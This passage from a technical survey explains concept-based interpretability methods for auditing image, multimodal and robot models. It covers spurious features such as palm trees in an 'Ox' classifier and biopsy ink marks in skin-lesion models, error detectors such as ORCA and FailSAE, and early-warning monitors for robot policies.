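SemanticLens has two scores for this problem. Clarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of patches:

$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{p}_j).$$

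It is 1 when all the patches have the same direction in the shared space. For polysemanticity, a clustering algorithm divides the patches into two groups. Adding up the vectors in each group gives **g**<sub>1</sub> and **g**<sub>2</sub>, and

$$\text{polysemanticity} = 1-\cos(\mathbf{g}_1,\mathbf{g}_2).$$

The crane unit, whose groups have a cosine similarity of 0.2, therefore scores 0.8.

Two sets of patches can have the same clarity but different polysemanticity. If two patches show birds and two show machinery, with a similarity of 0.8 within each pair and 0.18 across pairs, clarity is 0.39 and polysemanticity is again 0.8. If all four patches are instead loosely alike, with a similarity of 0.39 between any two, clarity is the same but polysemanticity falls to 0.44, because no division produces two distinct themes. Low clarity may therefore indicate either a vague or abstract concept or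 a mix of two concepts.

To check the scores against human judgment, Dreyer and colleagues showed online participants the 20 top patches of a unit and asked how many themes they saw. They discarded participants who often failed on control grids, some of which mixed the patches of two clear units. Across their studies, computed and perceived scores correlated at 0.74 or more, and the polysemanticity score matched people's answers better than clarity did. However, the clustering always produces two groups, even for a unit with one meaning. In four ordinary networks the researchers trained on a small part of ImageNet, average polysemanticity lay between 0.83 and 0.92. A score of 0.8 therefore does not by itself indicate a problem, and the measure is more useful for ranking units or comparing networks.

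### What the "Ox" class had learned

Dreyer and colleagues carried out a complete audit of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using the class "Ox" as their main example. They first listed features one might expect the network to use, including horns, hooves, fur, grassland and several breeds. Some units were highly relevant to "Ox" but aligned with the list no better than with an empty caption. The image patches for these units showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. All three appear with oxen in the training data, where some pictures show farmers ploughing with oxen, palms in the background or a copyright mark.

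TCAV would have found these concepts only if someone had thought of testing them. Here they turned up because the audit covers every relevant unit, including those that nobody can label in advance. It also shows where else a unit matters. The unit for an Indian person contributed strongly to "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw", and the watermark unit to "Lakeland Terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe". (One detail is unclear. The paper gives the number 179 to the unit for an Indian person and also to a unit that it elsewhere labels "long fur". This could be a slip, or one unit could have both readings.)

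The researchers then added the newly found concepts to the spurious list and tested whether they affect the output. They used an image generator to make pictures with the spurious concepts and no ox, and used the AUROC to measure how reliably real ox photographs received a higher "Ox" score than these pictures. The AUROC stayed above 0.98 for pictures of an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart alone. It fell to 0.91 for pictures that combined all three, showing an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, and "Ox" was among the network's five highest-ranked classes for more than half of them. The pictures with one concept are a helpful baseline because they come from the same generator and hardly confuse the network. The concepts mislead the network mainly in combination, as one would expect if each adds a little to the class score.

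A comparison with VGG-16, an older classifier, also supports the diagnosis. Both networks had relevant units for carts and savanna, but only the ResNet50 had them for palm trees, Indian people and watermarks. As this difference would predict, palm trees raised the "Ox" score more in the ResNet50. This is good evidence that the audit found concepts the network uses, but weaker evidence about the individual units, because the experiment changed the pictures rather than the units.

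For 26 further classes, the researchers listed about fifteen expected concepts each, such as "long metal boom" and "steel cables" for the class "crane". Every class had at least one relevant unit that didn't align with its list. For example, snow was relevant to "shovel", a child to "screwdriver" and a Black person to "steel drum". These associations are only suspected mistakes, because the researchers report no generated-image test for these classes. A unit can also fail to align because the list is incomplete, and it isn't always easy to decide what belongs on it. For oxen, the researchers first listed "pulling carts" as an expected concept and later listed "cart" as a spurious one.

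### A melanoma classifier, from diagnosis to repair

The same researchers carried out a second audit and followed it with a repair. They trained a VGG-16 to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions, using 25,331 close-up photographs of skin from the ISIC 2019 challenge. The valid concepts were the signs dermatologists look for: asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour, a large diameter and change over time. The spurious concepts included hairs, rulers, plasters, ink and reddened skin. For the labels, they used a vision-language model trained on skin lesions.

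The network had units for valid signs, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion. It also had unit 403 for measuring scales, unit 508 for blue plasters and unit 272 for red skin. Red skin and plasters were strongly relevant to the class "other", while scales were slightly more relevant to "melanoma". The test data contained no melanoma with a plaster or red skin, which suggests how the network could have learned to associate these features with "other". A melanoma next to a plaster might therefore get a falsely reassuring answer.

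Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, they removed 40 units they had labelled as spurious from the 512 in the next-to-last layer. In the second, they retrained the network after changing its training data. They used the suspicious units to find training images with artefacts, deleted those images, and pasted artefacts at random onto others so that a plaster or ruler no longer indicated the class. Both repairs raised accuracy on clean test images, and accuracy on melanoma rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

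Despite that figure, removing the units wasn't an adequate fix. When the researchers added rulers, plasters and a red tint to clean images, the pruned network was almost as sensitive to them as the original. Under the red tint, its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma still dropped by over 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced the effect of all three artefacts. The artefacts evidently also affected the output by routes other than the 40 units. Other units may carry the same information less visibly.

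The result for the red tint doesn't fit the diagnosis neatly either. If red skin counts towards "other", then reddening a lesion from that class should make the classifier more likely to be right, yet accuracy fell. Perhaps the tint also changed the colour of the lesion itself, which is a legitimate sign of melanoma. The audit was most useful for finding the images that had to change, while its list of units was a poor guide to which units could be deleted.

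### Ink marks and the wording of a prompt

Multimodal models, which take text and images and answer in text, have no fixed set of class scores to audit. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore used concept vectors instead of single units in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. Their method, Visual Concept Ranking, tests up to the 20,000 most common English words plus medical terms. A vision-language model scores how well each word fits each image. For each word, a linear regression predicts these scores from the multimodal model's activations, and the regression's weights, scaled to length 1, form the concept vector **v**.

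The importance of the concept is the average slope of the output along that vector:

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla S(\mathbf{a}_i)\cdot\mathbf{v}.$$

Here **a**<sub>*i*</sub> is the activation vector for image *i*, *N* is the number of images, and *S* is the log-probability that the model completes its answer with "malignant". The gradient ∇*S* contains the slope for every unit. A TCAV score measures only how often the slope is positive, while ψ also reflects its size. The researchers repeat the calculation on resampled images and apply a strict significance threshold, because some of the 20,000 words would otherwise appear significant by chance. A significant result means the slope is consistent, but the slope may still be small.

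They tested the method on simple drawings, where they could control what the model learned. They trained versions of OpenFlamingo, an open multimodal model, on shapes whose features correlated with the answer to varying degrees, then measured how much each feature actually changed the output. Importance scores correlated with these true effects at 0.53 overall and above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features. The method failed for the two pairs that concerned position (left or right, top or bottom).

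In a harder test, a feature was negatively correlated with the answer "positive" in the training images but positively correlated with it in the audit images. Visual Concept Ranking gave the feature's effect the correct sign in 92% of the trained models, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated concepts with outputs. Hospitals are likely to face this situation, since they may audit a model on their own patients without access to its training data.

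In the skin study, adding worked examples to the prompt made OpenFlamingo better at recognising malignant lesions on dark skin but worse on light skin. The concepts that raised the probability of "malignant" included "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin). The images that scored highest on these vectors showed the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy, not tattoos or bleeds. The ink concepts were significant in every setting except light skin with worked examples in the prompt.

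Janizek and colleagues tested this by drawing four purple dots on generated pictures of healthy skin. The dots raised the probability of "malignant" on dark skin whether or not the prompt included worked examples, but on light skin only when it didn't. The concept's effect is unstable because it varies with the prompt and the patient's skin. The experiment confirms that ink influences the model, but not that ink explains the difference in performance between skin types. The pictures contained no lesions, so they can't be used to measure how many diagnoses the ink changes.

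In a larger version of OpenFlamingo, the words "neck", "collar" and "teeth" led the researchers to pictures of faces, and "hair" led them to scalps. The model assigned a lower probability to "malignant" when generated pictures had a face or scalp in the background than when they had plain skin. If this also happens with real patients, the model could miss cancers on the head. Overall accuracy would probably not reveal this, especially if most lesions in the test set are elsewhere on the body.

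### Clear units can be wrong and unclear ones harmless

The palm-tree and scale-bar units were easy to name from their patches, so an engineer who searched only for units with mixed meanings would have missed both. They are faulty because of the class they support, which no clarity score measures. Dreyer and colleagues found that more accurate networks with wider layers tend to have clearer units that align better with valid concepts. But in the "Ox" audit, the ResNet50 reacted more strongly to palm trees than VGG-16 did, even though its units were more specialised and many of VGG-16's were polysemantic.

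An unclear unit may still be useful. A ResNet50 with less extensive training had a unit for mop-like textures that supported both the "mop" class and the "Komondor" class, a dog whose white coat hangs in cords. The unit is a problem only if the rest of the network can't distinguish the two.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal reason not to treat mixed meanings as a fault. Its method splits a polysemantic unit into clearer subunits without changing any output of the network. For the inputs that activate the unit most, it calculates the contribution of each unit in the previous layer by multiplying that earlier unit's activation by the connecting weight. It then groups inputs with similar contributions and creates a subunit for each group. Each subunit receives the weights that matter mainly to its group, and the subunits share the remaining weights equally.

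Suppose that the crane unit receives input from three earlier units, for feathers (weight 1), steel lattice (weight 1) and long thin shapes (weight 0.8). In the marsh photograph their activations are 2.3, 0 and 1, which gives 2.3 + 0.8 = 3.1. In the photograph of the tower crane they are 0, 2.1 and 1, which gives 2.9. The division produces these readings:

| Photograph | Bird subunit | Machinery subunit | Sum (the original unit) |
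|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | 2.3 + 0.4 = 2.7 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| Tower crane | 0.4 | 2.1 + 0.4 = 2.5 | 2.9 |

Later layers receive only the sum of the two subunits, so splitting the polysemantic unit into two clearer ones doesn't change the network's predictions or mistakes. An engineer therefore can't tell from the unit's double meaning alone whether the network errs. The split still helps with diagnosis, because the engineer can now adjust the machinery subunit alone and see which predictions change.

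### The second model behind the labels

Both SemanticLens and Visual Concept Ranking take their labels from a vision-language model. Dreyer and colleagues warn that an audit becomes unreliable if this model performs poorly on the subject or has learned spurious correlations of its own. The worst case is a bias that the labelling model shares with the classifier. If the labelling model also associated carts with oxen, it might place a cart unit close to a valid description, and the audit would miss the error.

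Even among general-purpose models, the choice matters. To compare them, the researchers generated images for each label and measured how strongly the labelled unit responded, on a scale from 0 for the label with the weakest response to 1 for the label with the strongest. The average was 0.54 with Mobile-CLIP, the model they used for ImageNet, and 0.49 with a version of CLIP trained on the public LAION collection. The phrasing of the labels mattered about as much. Putting "a photograph of a" before each label raised Mobile-CLIP's average from 0.50 to 0.54.

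Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, examined the labelling models themselves. They trained SAEs with 30,000 features on the last layer of several versions of CLIP and found hundreds of features that contributed strongly to a match between an image and a text but didn't fit the text's meaning. Many arose from words with several senses, compound nouns (such as "cabbage butterfly", which includes the name of a vegetable), writing visible in the picture, or quirks of the dataset. Larger versions had the same problems. A unit that responds to printed words could therefore be labelled with whatever the words say.

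*From What to How* also describes a check that needs no labels. It records how much a feature usually contributes to an output on reference images, and compares this with its contribution *R* on a new image:

$$z = \frac{R-\mu}{s},$$

where μ is the average contribution on the reference images and *s* its standard deviation. A *z* above 3 marks the image for inspection. The same calculation works for units. If the crane unit's attribution to "wildlife" averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the 1.55 that it reached on the marsh photograph gives a *z* of 3.5. The warning would be a false alarm, since the photograph does show a bird, and someone still has to look at the picture to find that out.

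## Can a mixture of active concepts warn that a prediction is wrong?

The check in *From What to How* flagged the marsh photograph, which the network had classified correctly, because one unit contributed more than usual. One unusual activation is weak evidence of an error. A warning could instead compare many concepts. If a network answers "camel" while its strongest concepts belong partly to camels and partly to horses, the answer may be less reliable. Such a warning is worth building only if it adds enough to the one every classifier already provides.

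### The confidence that comes for free

A classifier computes a score *s<sub>c</sub>* for every class *c*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The maximum softmax probability is the largest probability a classifier assigns to any class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using it to detect errors because it tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

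In CLIP, the score of a class is 100 times the cosine similarity between the picture and the class name. If a picture has similarities of 0.28 with "camel", 0.27 with "llama" and 0.25 with "horse", and these are the only classes, the probability of "camel" is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−1</sup> + *e*<sup>−3</sup>) = 0.71. Lowering all three similarities by 0.10 doesn't change this probability, because it depends only on the differences between them. A sharp picture of a camel and a picture that barely shows an animal can therefore produce the same confidence.

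Even so, *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the baseline often detected errors better than several newer methods that represent a picture or text as a probability distribution instead of a single point. In *ViLU*, Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) measured AUROCs of 0.899 on CIFAR-10, 0.827 on CIFAR-100 and 0.808 on ImageNet for CLIP's maximum softmax probability.

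Besides the AUROC, researchers usually report the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate. They set the detector's threshold so that 95% of the correct answers pass, then measure the share of wrong answers that also pass. "Positive" here means an answer that the detector accepts as correct, so a false positive is a missed error rather than a false alarm.

### Counting attributes

Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, look directly for mixtures of active concepts. Their method, ORCA, describes each class by *K* visual attributes, such as "humps on back" and "shaggy coat" for a camel. For small datasets, a language model proposed attributes and the researchers picked the ten most distinctive per class by hand. For larger datasets, they started from a published collection and kept the attributes that best matched pictures of the class.

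CLIP scores the picture against every attribute of every class. ORCA sorts the scores, takes the top *K*, and predicts the class with the most attributes among them. Its confidence is

$$\frac{\text{number of the top } K \text{ attributes that belong to the predicted class}}{K}.$$

Suppose *K* = 10 and the top ten attributes are six camel attributes and four horse attributes. ORCA answers "camel" with a confidence of 0.6. If all ten were camel attributes, the confidence would be 1.

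This count ignores order, so a rank-weighted version gives the attribute in place *i* the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\log(K+2-i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log(j+1)}$$

and adds up the weights for each class. For *K* = 10 the weights fall from 0.137 for first place to 0.040 for tenth. If the camel attributes take the first six places, the confidence rises to 0.73. If the horse attributes take the first four places, camel gets only 0.49 and horse 0.51, so the answer itself changes to "horse".

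The table gives results for the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. Each cell has the AUROC, followed by the share of wrong predictions accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct ones. The first column uses the maximum softmax probability computed from class names alone, and the second computes it from the average score of each class's attributes. EuroSAT and RESISC45 are collections of satellite and aerial images.

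| Dataset | Class names | Attributes, averaged | ORCA, counted | ORCA, rank-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.889 / 58.7% | 0.893 / 58.8% | 0.873 / 50.5% | 0.890 / 52.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.812 / 71.1% | 0.825 / 67.4% | 0.834 / 67.4% | 0.834 / 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.794 / 72.9% | 0.808 / 71.3% | 0.808 / 69.2% | 0.809 / 71.7% |
| EuroSAT | 0.764 / 80.2% | 0.739 / 77.5% | 0.762 / 77.8% | 0.776 / 71.3% |
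| RESISC45 | 0.779 / 80.4% | 0.775 / 82.3% | 0.777 / 86.3% | 0.782 / 76.5% |

On CIFAR-10, counting lowers the AUROC but misses fewer errors at the chosen threshold. Out of 1,000 pictures, CLIP with class names gets about 111 wrong, and the baseline catches 46 of them, with 44 false alarms. ORCA gets about 107 wrong and catches 53, with 45 false alarms. The gain is useful but modest, and it doesn't hold for every version of CLIP. With the ResNet-101 version, the counting method misses 66.1% of errors on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.0% for the baseline.

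Much of the benefit on ImageNet also comes from having attributes. Averaging them gives an AUROC of 0.808, and looking for mixtures adds at most 0.001. The mixture matters more on EuroSAT, where rank-weighting beats averaging by almost 0.04. These comparisons aren't entirely fair, because each method makes its own predictions, so the detectors are tested on different sets of errors. On CIFAR-100, for example, describing the classes by attributes raises accuracy from 58% to about 66%.

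ORCA provides a list of the competing attributes as well as a score. In one picture, a ship stands near a road and CLIP predicts "automobile" with high confidence. The top ten attributes include "road vehicle" and "four wheels" for automobiles, and "cargo area" and "trailer" for trucks. This mixture lowers ORCA's confidence and suggests that the road caused the error. In another picture, which shows a distant sailboat against blue water, the listed attributes include some for airplanes and birds.

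Such lists are easy to overinterpret. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared CLIP's scores for a given concept on images with and without it. The images without the concept scored higher in 40 to 50% of cases, and random guessing would give 50%. Finding "four wheels" among the top ten is therefore weak evidence that CLIP detected wheels. The attribute may rank highly just because its wording is close to "automobile" in CLIP's embedding space.

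ORCA also depends on how distinct the classes are. Horses and deer both have hooves, long legs and a tail, so a correctly classified horse may produce a mixed list and a false alarm. ORCA also can't detect an error when all the top attributes belong to the same wrong class, because the list isn't mixed.

### When class-specific concepts fade

ORCA always selects *K* attributes, however poorly they match the picture, so a mixed list can mean that the picture fits two classes well or that it fits none. The bird-against-machinery vector had the same problem with the empty beach. An SAE can separate these cases because its features may all stay inactive when the picture fits no class.

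In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) built a failure detector on such features. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into patches and computes an activation vector for each. Their SAE converts the vectors from the second-to-last layer into activations of 49,152 features. The method averages each feature over the patches, keeps the 300 largest averages and sets the rest to zero. A small five-layer network then predicts one of four outcomes: a correct answer, or an error on a picture that is ordinary, corrupted, or altered to fool the model.

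Training has three stages:

1. The SAE learns to reconstruct activation vectors from ImageNet pictures with few active features, as usual.
2. The SAE stays fixed while the small network learns to predict the four outcomes from labelled examples.
3. Both continue training together on further labelled examples, with the reconstruction error, the sparsity penalty and the prediction error added up.

The labelled examples include pictures with noise, blur, spatter or exaggerated colours, as well as two types of attack. Ma, Liu and Zhu built the test set in a similar way from other pictures, so the detector had already been trained on the kinds of damage it was tested on.

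For the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, FailSAE's AUROC for telling errors from correct answers was 0.939 on CIFAR-10, 0.856 on CIFAR-100 and 0.814 on ImageNet. The best competing method, a separately trained network called SuperMentor, reached 0.917, 0.806 and 0.776. Rank-weighted ORCA reached 0.853, 0.773 and 0.605, and its ImageNet result was far below its earlier 0.809. The damaged pictures probably account for much of that drop, since an attack can push a picture firmly towards a wrong class and its attributes. The comparison leaves out the maximum softmax probability, so it doesn't show how much FailSAE improves on a baseline that needs no extra training.

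The result was also weaker on other models. The ImageNet figure fell to 0.709 with a larger version of CLIP and to 0.705 with SigLIP, a similar vision-language model.

### How much the SAE contributes

Ma, Liu and Zhu also left out parts of the method to see which of them mattered. These are the AUROCs:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation vectors, no SAE | 0.776 | 0.682 | 0.646 |
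| SAE without stage 3 | 0.821 | 0.734 | 0.702 |
| SAE without stage 2 | 0.908 | 0.802 | 0.774 |
| All three stages | 0.939 | 0.856 | 0.814 |

An ordinary SAE improves on the raw vectors by about 0.05. The joint training in stage 3 adds another 0.11 to 0.12, about 70% of the total gain. In that stage the SAE becomes, in effect, an additional layer of the failure detector. The paper describes the raw-vector baseline only as trained without the SAE. A fairer baseline would include an ordinary layer of the same size, trained on the same labelled examples. Without that comparison, the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from sparse concepts and how much from extra trainable parameters.

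Raw vectors can do better than this baseline suggests. Lafon and colleagues trained a detector on CLIP's final vectors for the picture and the class names, with no SAE, and reached 0.983 on CIFAR-10, 0.915 on CIFAR-100 and 0.895 on ImageNet. They used a different version of CLIP and undamaged pictures, so we can't use these figures to rank the two detectors.

Their ablation suggests that FailSAE lacks a useful input, the class that CLIP predicted. A detector that received only the picture's vector scored 0.787 on ImageNet, worse than using the maximum softmax probability, but adding the vector of the predicted class name raised the score to 0.888. FailSAE's small network can learn from a picture's features which pictures tend to cause errors, but without CLIP's answer it can't directly check whether the active concepts fit the chosen class.

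A detector trained on failures may also learn failures specific to one dataset. When Lafon and colleagues trained theirs on a large collection of captioned web images and tested it on 12 other datasets, it missed 68.6% of errors on average, while the maximum softmax probability missed 70.5%. The detector did worse than this baseline on four of the 12 datasets.

### What changes inside CLIP

For the analysis of failures, Ma, Liu and Zhu needed to know which features belong to a class. They took the ten pictures that activate a feature most and calculated the entropy of their class labels:

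$$-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c,$$

where *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of the ten pictures in class *c*. The result is 0 if all ten belong to one class and 3.3 if each belongs to a different one. Features with low entropy count as class-specific. The rest are ambiguous or respond to style, such as a colour scheme or texture.

They then listed the 1,000 features that were most often active on pictures CLIP got right, and did the same for each type of error:

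| Pictures | Class-specific features | Ambiguous or style features |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 703 | 297 |
| Errors on ordinary pictures | 586 | 414 |
| Errors on corrupted pictures | 616 | 384 |
| Errors on attacked pictures | 627 | 373 |

When CLIP got corrupted pictures of triumphal arches wrong, for instance, a feature for the underside of an arch dropped off the list, and a feature whose top pictures shared a style but no subject appeared on it. For sports cars, a feature for two-door convertibles dropped off.

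Corruption could produce this pattern without any connection to errors. Blur removes details from a picture, and features for those details may fade whether or not CLIP still gets the answer right. Comparing blurred pictures that CLIP gets right with those it gets wrong would settle that. The shift on ordinary pictures is more convincing because it involves no corruption and is the largest of the three, but it could also arise because hard classes have fewer features of their own.

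The SAE's training also favours this result, because stage 3 rewarded features that distinguish failures from successes. Relative to an ordinary SAE, average label entropy fell from 2.60 to 1.96, while reconstruction error rose from 0.0015 to 0.0019. People who inspected the top pictures for the most strongly active 1% of features found a consistent class concept in 44.1% of those features, compared with 23.8% for the ordinary SAE. The tuned SAE's features are easier to name, but they describe CLIP in terms that researchers selected for predicting its errors.

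*Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar fading in a network that outlines tumours in medical scans, using SAEs not tuned on failures. On prostate scans, fewer features were active when the network failed, and those that were active were weaker. In a typical pair of cases, features for the regions of the prostate were active in both, but a tumour feature was strong only in the case where the outline was right. This pattern looks more like a missing concept than a conflict between two concepts.

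Ma, Peng and colleagues trained a detector on these features and tested it on prostate scans from another collection. Its AUROC was 0.736, compared with 0.500 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.531 for the best confidence measure. This is good evidence that the activations contain information that the output confidence lacks. But the detector was trained on labelled failures, unlike the confidence measures. The study also didn't include a detector trained on raw activations, so it doesn't show that the advantage came from the SAE.

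### Correcting the answer at run time

Ma, Liu and Zhu used the warning to try to correct the prediction. One type of attack pastes a small disruptive patch into the picture. When the detector flags an attack, the method slides a rectangular mask across the picture to find a position where the detector's confidence that the answer is correct rises above 0.85. It then leaves the mask there and runs CLIP again. On ImageNet, this corrected 81.2% of the errors caused by patch attacks. The method suits these attacks especially well because covering the patch removes the cause of the error.

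Their other repair changes the features. When CLIP mistook a corrupted picture of a truck for an automobile, the researchers set features associated with "automobile" to zero and rebuilt the activation vectors from the remaining features. They repeated this with more features until the detector accepted CLIP's new answer, "truck". They give only this example and no success rate. It is also a weak test of what caused the error, since removing enough evidence for any class will eventually change the answer. It would be useful to measure how often the procedure produces the right class, and how many correct answers it makes wrong after a false alarm.

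### Reading a robot's features as it works

A robot's failure develops over time, unlike an image classifier's error, and a warning is only useful if it comes early enough. Several recent studies therefore track activations through whole attempts at a task. They use vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. One of the best known is OpenVLA, which researchers often test on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks.

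Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, show that a high AUROC can make an alarm look better than it is. They covered part of the camera image and trained a linear classifier on OpenVLA's raw activations to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.972 within failed attempts, but it also gave an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt when nothing blocked the camera. The training and test attempts also started from the same positions. When the researchers shifted the image instead of covering it, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

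In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) tested whether a robot's failure can be predicted while it can still succeed. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten LIBERO tasks, and it succeeded in 51.6% of attempts. They applied an SAE with 2,048 features to activations from the model's first layer. At each step, a simple classifier used the average activations over the most recent 40 steps to predict whether the attempt would succeed.

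To find out when a failure became unavoidable, the researchers restored the simulator to various moments in the failed attempts and let the robot continue four times from each, with some randomness in its movements. The point of no return is the moment from which continuations no longer succeed. Four continuations give only a rough estimate, and it applies only to this robot policy, since a better one might still have recovered after that point.

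Over all steps of the 95 attempts kept for testing, the SAE features gave an AUROC of 0.81 and the raw activations 0.80. Before the point of no return, the figures were 0.71 and 0.65, with 95% intervals of 0.62 to 0.79 and 0.57 to 0.74. Only 25 failures entered this comparison, and the intervals overlap too much to show an advantage for the SAE. (In a language-model audit discussed below, raw activations also predicted as well as features.)

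Raising the alarm threshold reduced false alarms, but the alarm also caught fewer failures in time and gave less warning. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 88% of failures before the point of no return, typically 190 steps ahead, but it also went off in 64% of successful attempts. At 0.9, it went off in 14% of successful attempts and caught 33% of failures in time, typically 70 steps ahead.

Rogers and colleagues compared their classifier with a rule that always predicts the more common outcome at a given step. This accounts for successful attempts ending early, which means that nearly all attempts still running at a late step will fail. But a classifier could still beat the rule by recognising the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts at putting a book in a caddy but in only 12% of attempts at putting two moka pots on a stove. Scoring each of the 500 attempts only by how often its task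 fails gives an AUROC of about 0.70, and the SAE features scored 0.68 during the first 80 steps. Much of the early warning may therefore come from identifying difficult tasks.

The same problem affects individual features. Rogers and colleagues looked at the 30 attempts in which each feature was most active, and searched for features where almost all of them failed. For three of the top four features, 29 of the 30 attempts failed, but all 30 came from the moka-pot task, where a random choice of 30 would contain about 26 failures. Feature 480 is more interesting because its 30 attempts came from four tasks, and 29 failed. Its activation often rose when the arm stalled next to an object, but in a microwave task it rose while the robot held a mug near the open door, so a name based on one task would have been wrong for the other.

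### Features that flicker

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) kept only features they could name. Before looking at any activations, they fixed a list of concepts, such as "the bowl is grasped" and "the gripper closes next". They named a feature after a concept if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active, and they checked the name on other attempts.

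The MIND monitor records five numbers for each named feature at each step: whether it is active, how much of the time it was active over three windows of 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switched on or off over the last 16 frames. The switching rate measures instability directly. A feature that is off for eight frames and then on for eight has a rate of about 0.06, while one that alternates every frame has a rate near 1, although both are active half the time. In one failed attempt to pick up a bowl, the feature for an upcoming downward movement kept switching on and off while the arm hovered above the table.

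When the researchers removed the running averages and the switching rate, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on one group of OpenVLA tasks and from 0.92 to 0.79 on another. A feature's history clearly matters, but because they removed both together, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from losing the switching rate.

For the robot model π0.5 in simulation, a monitor using named features reached an AUROC of 0.991, and the same kind of monitor using the full raw activations reached 0.988. At the chosen thresholds, the named-feature monitor caught 99% of failures instead of 95%, with false alarms in 3% of successful attempts instead of 6%. Its typical alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the raw-activation monitor. A rule that raised an alarm whenever an attempt took unusually long needed 158 steps.

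These alarms detect failures that have already begun, an easier task than the one Rogers and colleagues set, so the AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.71 don't conflict. Ahmed and colleagues also found much weaker results on a physical robot, where little of the failure was visible because an operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds. The named features scored 0.70 on a stove task and 0.60 on a cup task, compared with 0.74 and 0.61 for raw activations, and all the intervals included the score expected from guessing.

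Raw activations detect failures about as well as named features do, so the main advantage of named features is that they help explain the failure. In the linear version of the monitor, the alarm score is a sum, so one can calculate each concept's contribution exactly. Suppose the gripper closes short of a bowl. If the feature for closing next was active but the feature for being near the bowl was not, the monitor reports the error as a decision to close too early.

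The researchers tested whether such features influence OpenVLA by holding one at a high value while the robot worked. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, this raised the share of movements in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, the same intervention pushed the arm the opposite way. Raising the feature for moving forward along one axis cut such movements from 36% to 6%. So a feature that reliably predicts a movement can still make that movement less frequent when raised.

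A language model turned the monitor's record into a short written diagnosis, which named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. A mechanical rule applied to the same record got 16 right. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these results to their list of concepts, which doesn't cover the stages of a task finely enough to distinguish the types of failure.

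## Can concepts show where an image classifier's errors come from?

Even after a warning that a prediction is probably wrong, an engineer needs to find the cause of the error before she can repair the network. She can check whether a concept matters more in some parts of the training data than in others, group the errors by the concepts that the network identified incorrectly, or trace a single image through the layers.

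### The cat on the bed

Suppose many of the cat photographs in a training set show a cat on a bed. The network may learn to treat a bed as evidence for "cat" and then misclassify a dog on a bed. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) proposed finding such concepts by checking how much their influence on the class varies between groups of images. The bed's influence should vary because beds appear in some groups of cat pictures and not in others. The influence of the cat's shape should stay about the same because nearly all cat pictures show it.

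Their method, DISC, needs a bank of candidate concepts. Wu and colleagues had an image generator make 200 pictures for each of 224 concepts, such as "bed", "snow" and "stripes", and fitted a concept vector to each. The search then has four steps:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way. Within each class, cluster the images by their activations and the classifier's predictions, typically into two or three clusters.
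2. Combine one cluster from each class into an "environment", a smaller dataset that contains every class.
3. For each environment, calculate how training on its images alone would change the weights of the network's last layer, and how far this change points along each concept vector.
4. Measure how much the result varies between environments.

If **m**<sub>*j*</sub> is the change that environment *j* would make to the weights of a class, and **v**<sub>*i*</sub> is the vector of concept *i*, the concept sensitivity is

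$$S_i = \mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{m}_1,\ \mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{m}_2,\ \dots,\ \mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{m}_k\right),$$

where *k* is the number of environments. DISC calculates it for the class that the concept favours most when one adds up all the environments. (The published formula uses the gradient of the loss instead of the weight change. This reverses the sign but leaves the variance as it is.)

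Suppose "bed" scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 for the class "cat" in three environments, and "cat's ears" scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. The variances are 0.127 and 0.007, so DISC would treat the bed as spurious but not the ears.

The repair keeps the cat pictures as they are and adds beds to pictures of other classes. DISC blends a training image **x** with a concept image **x**<sub>*c*</sub>,

$$\mathbf{x}' = \lambda\mathbf{x} + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{x}_c,$$

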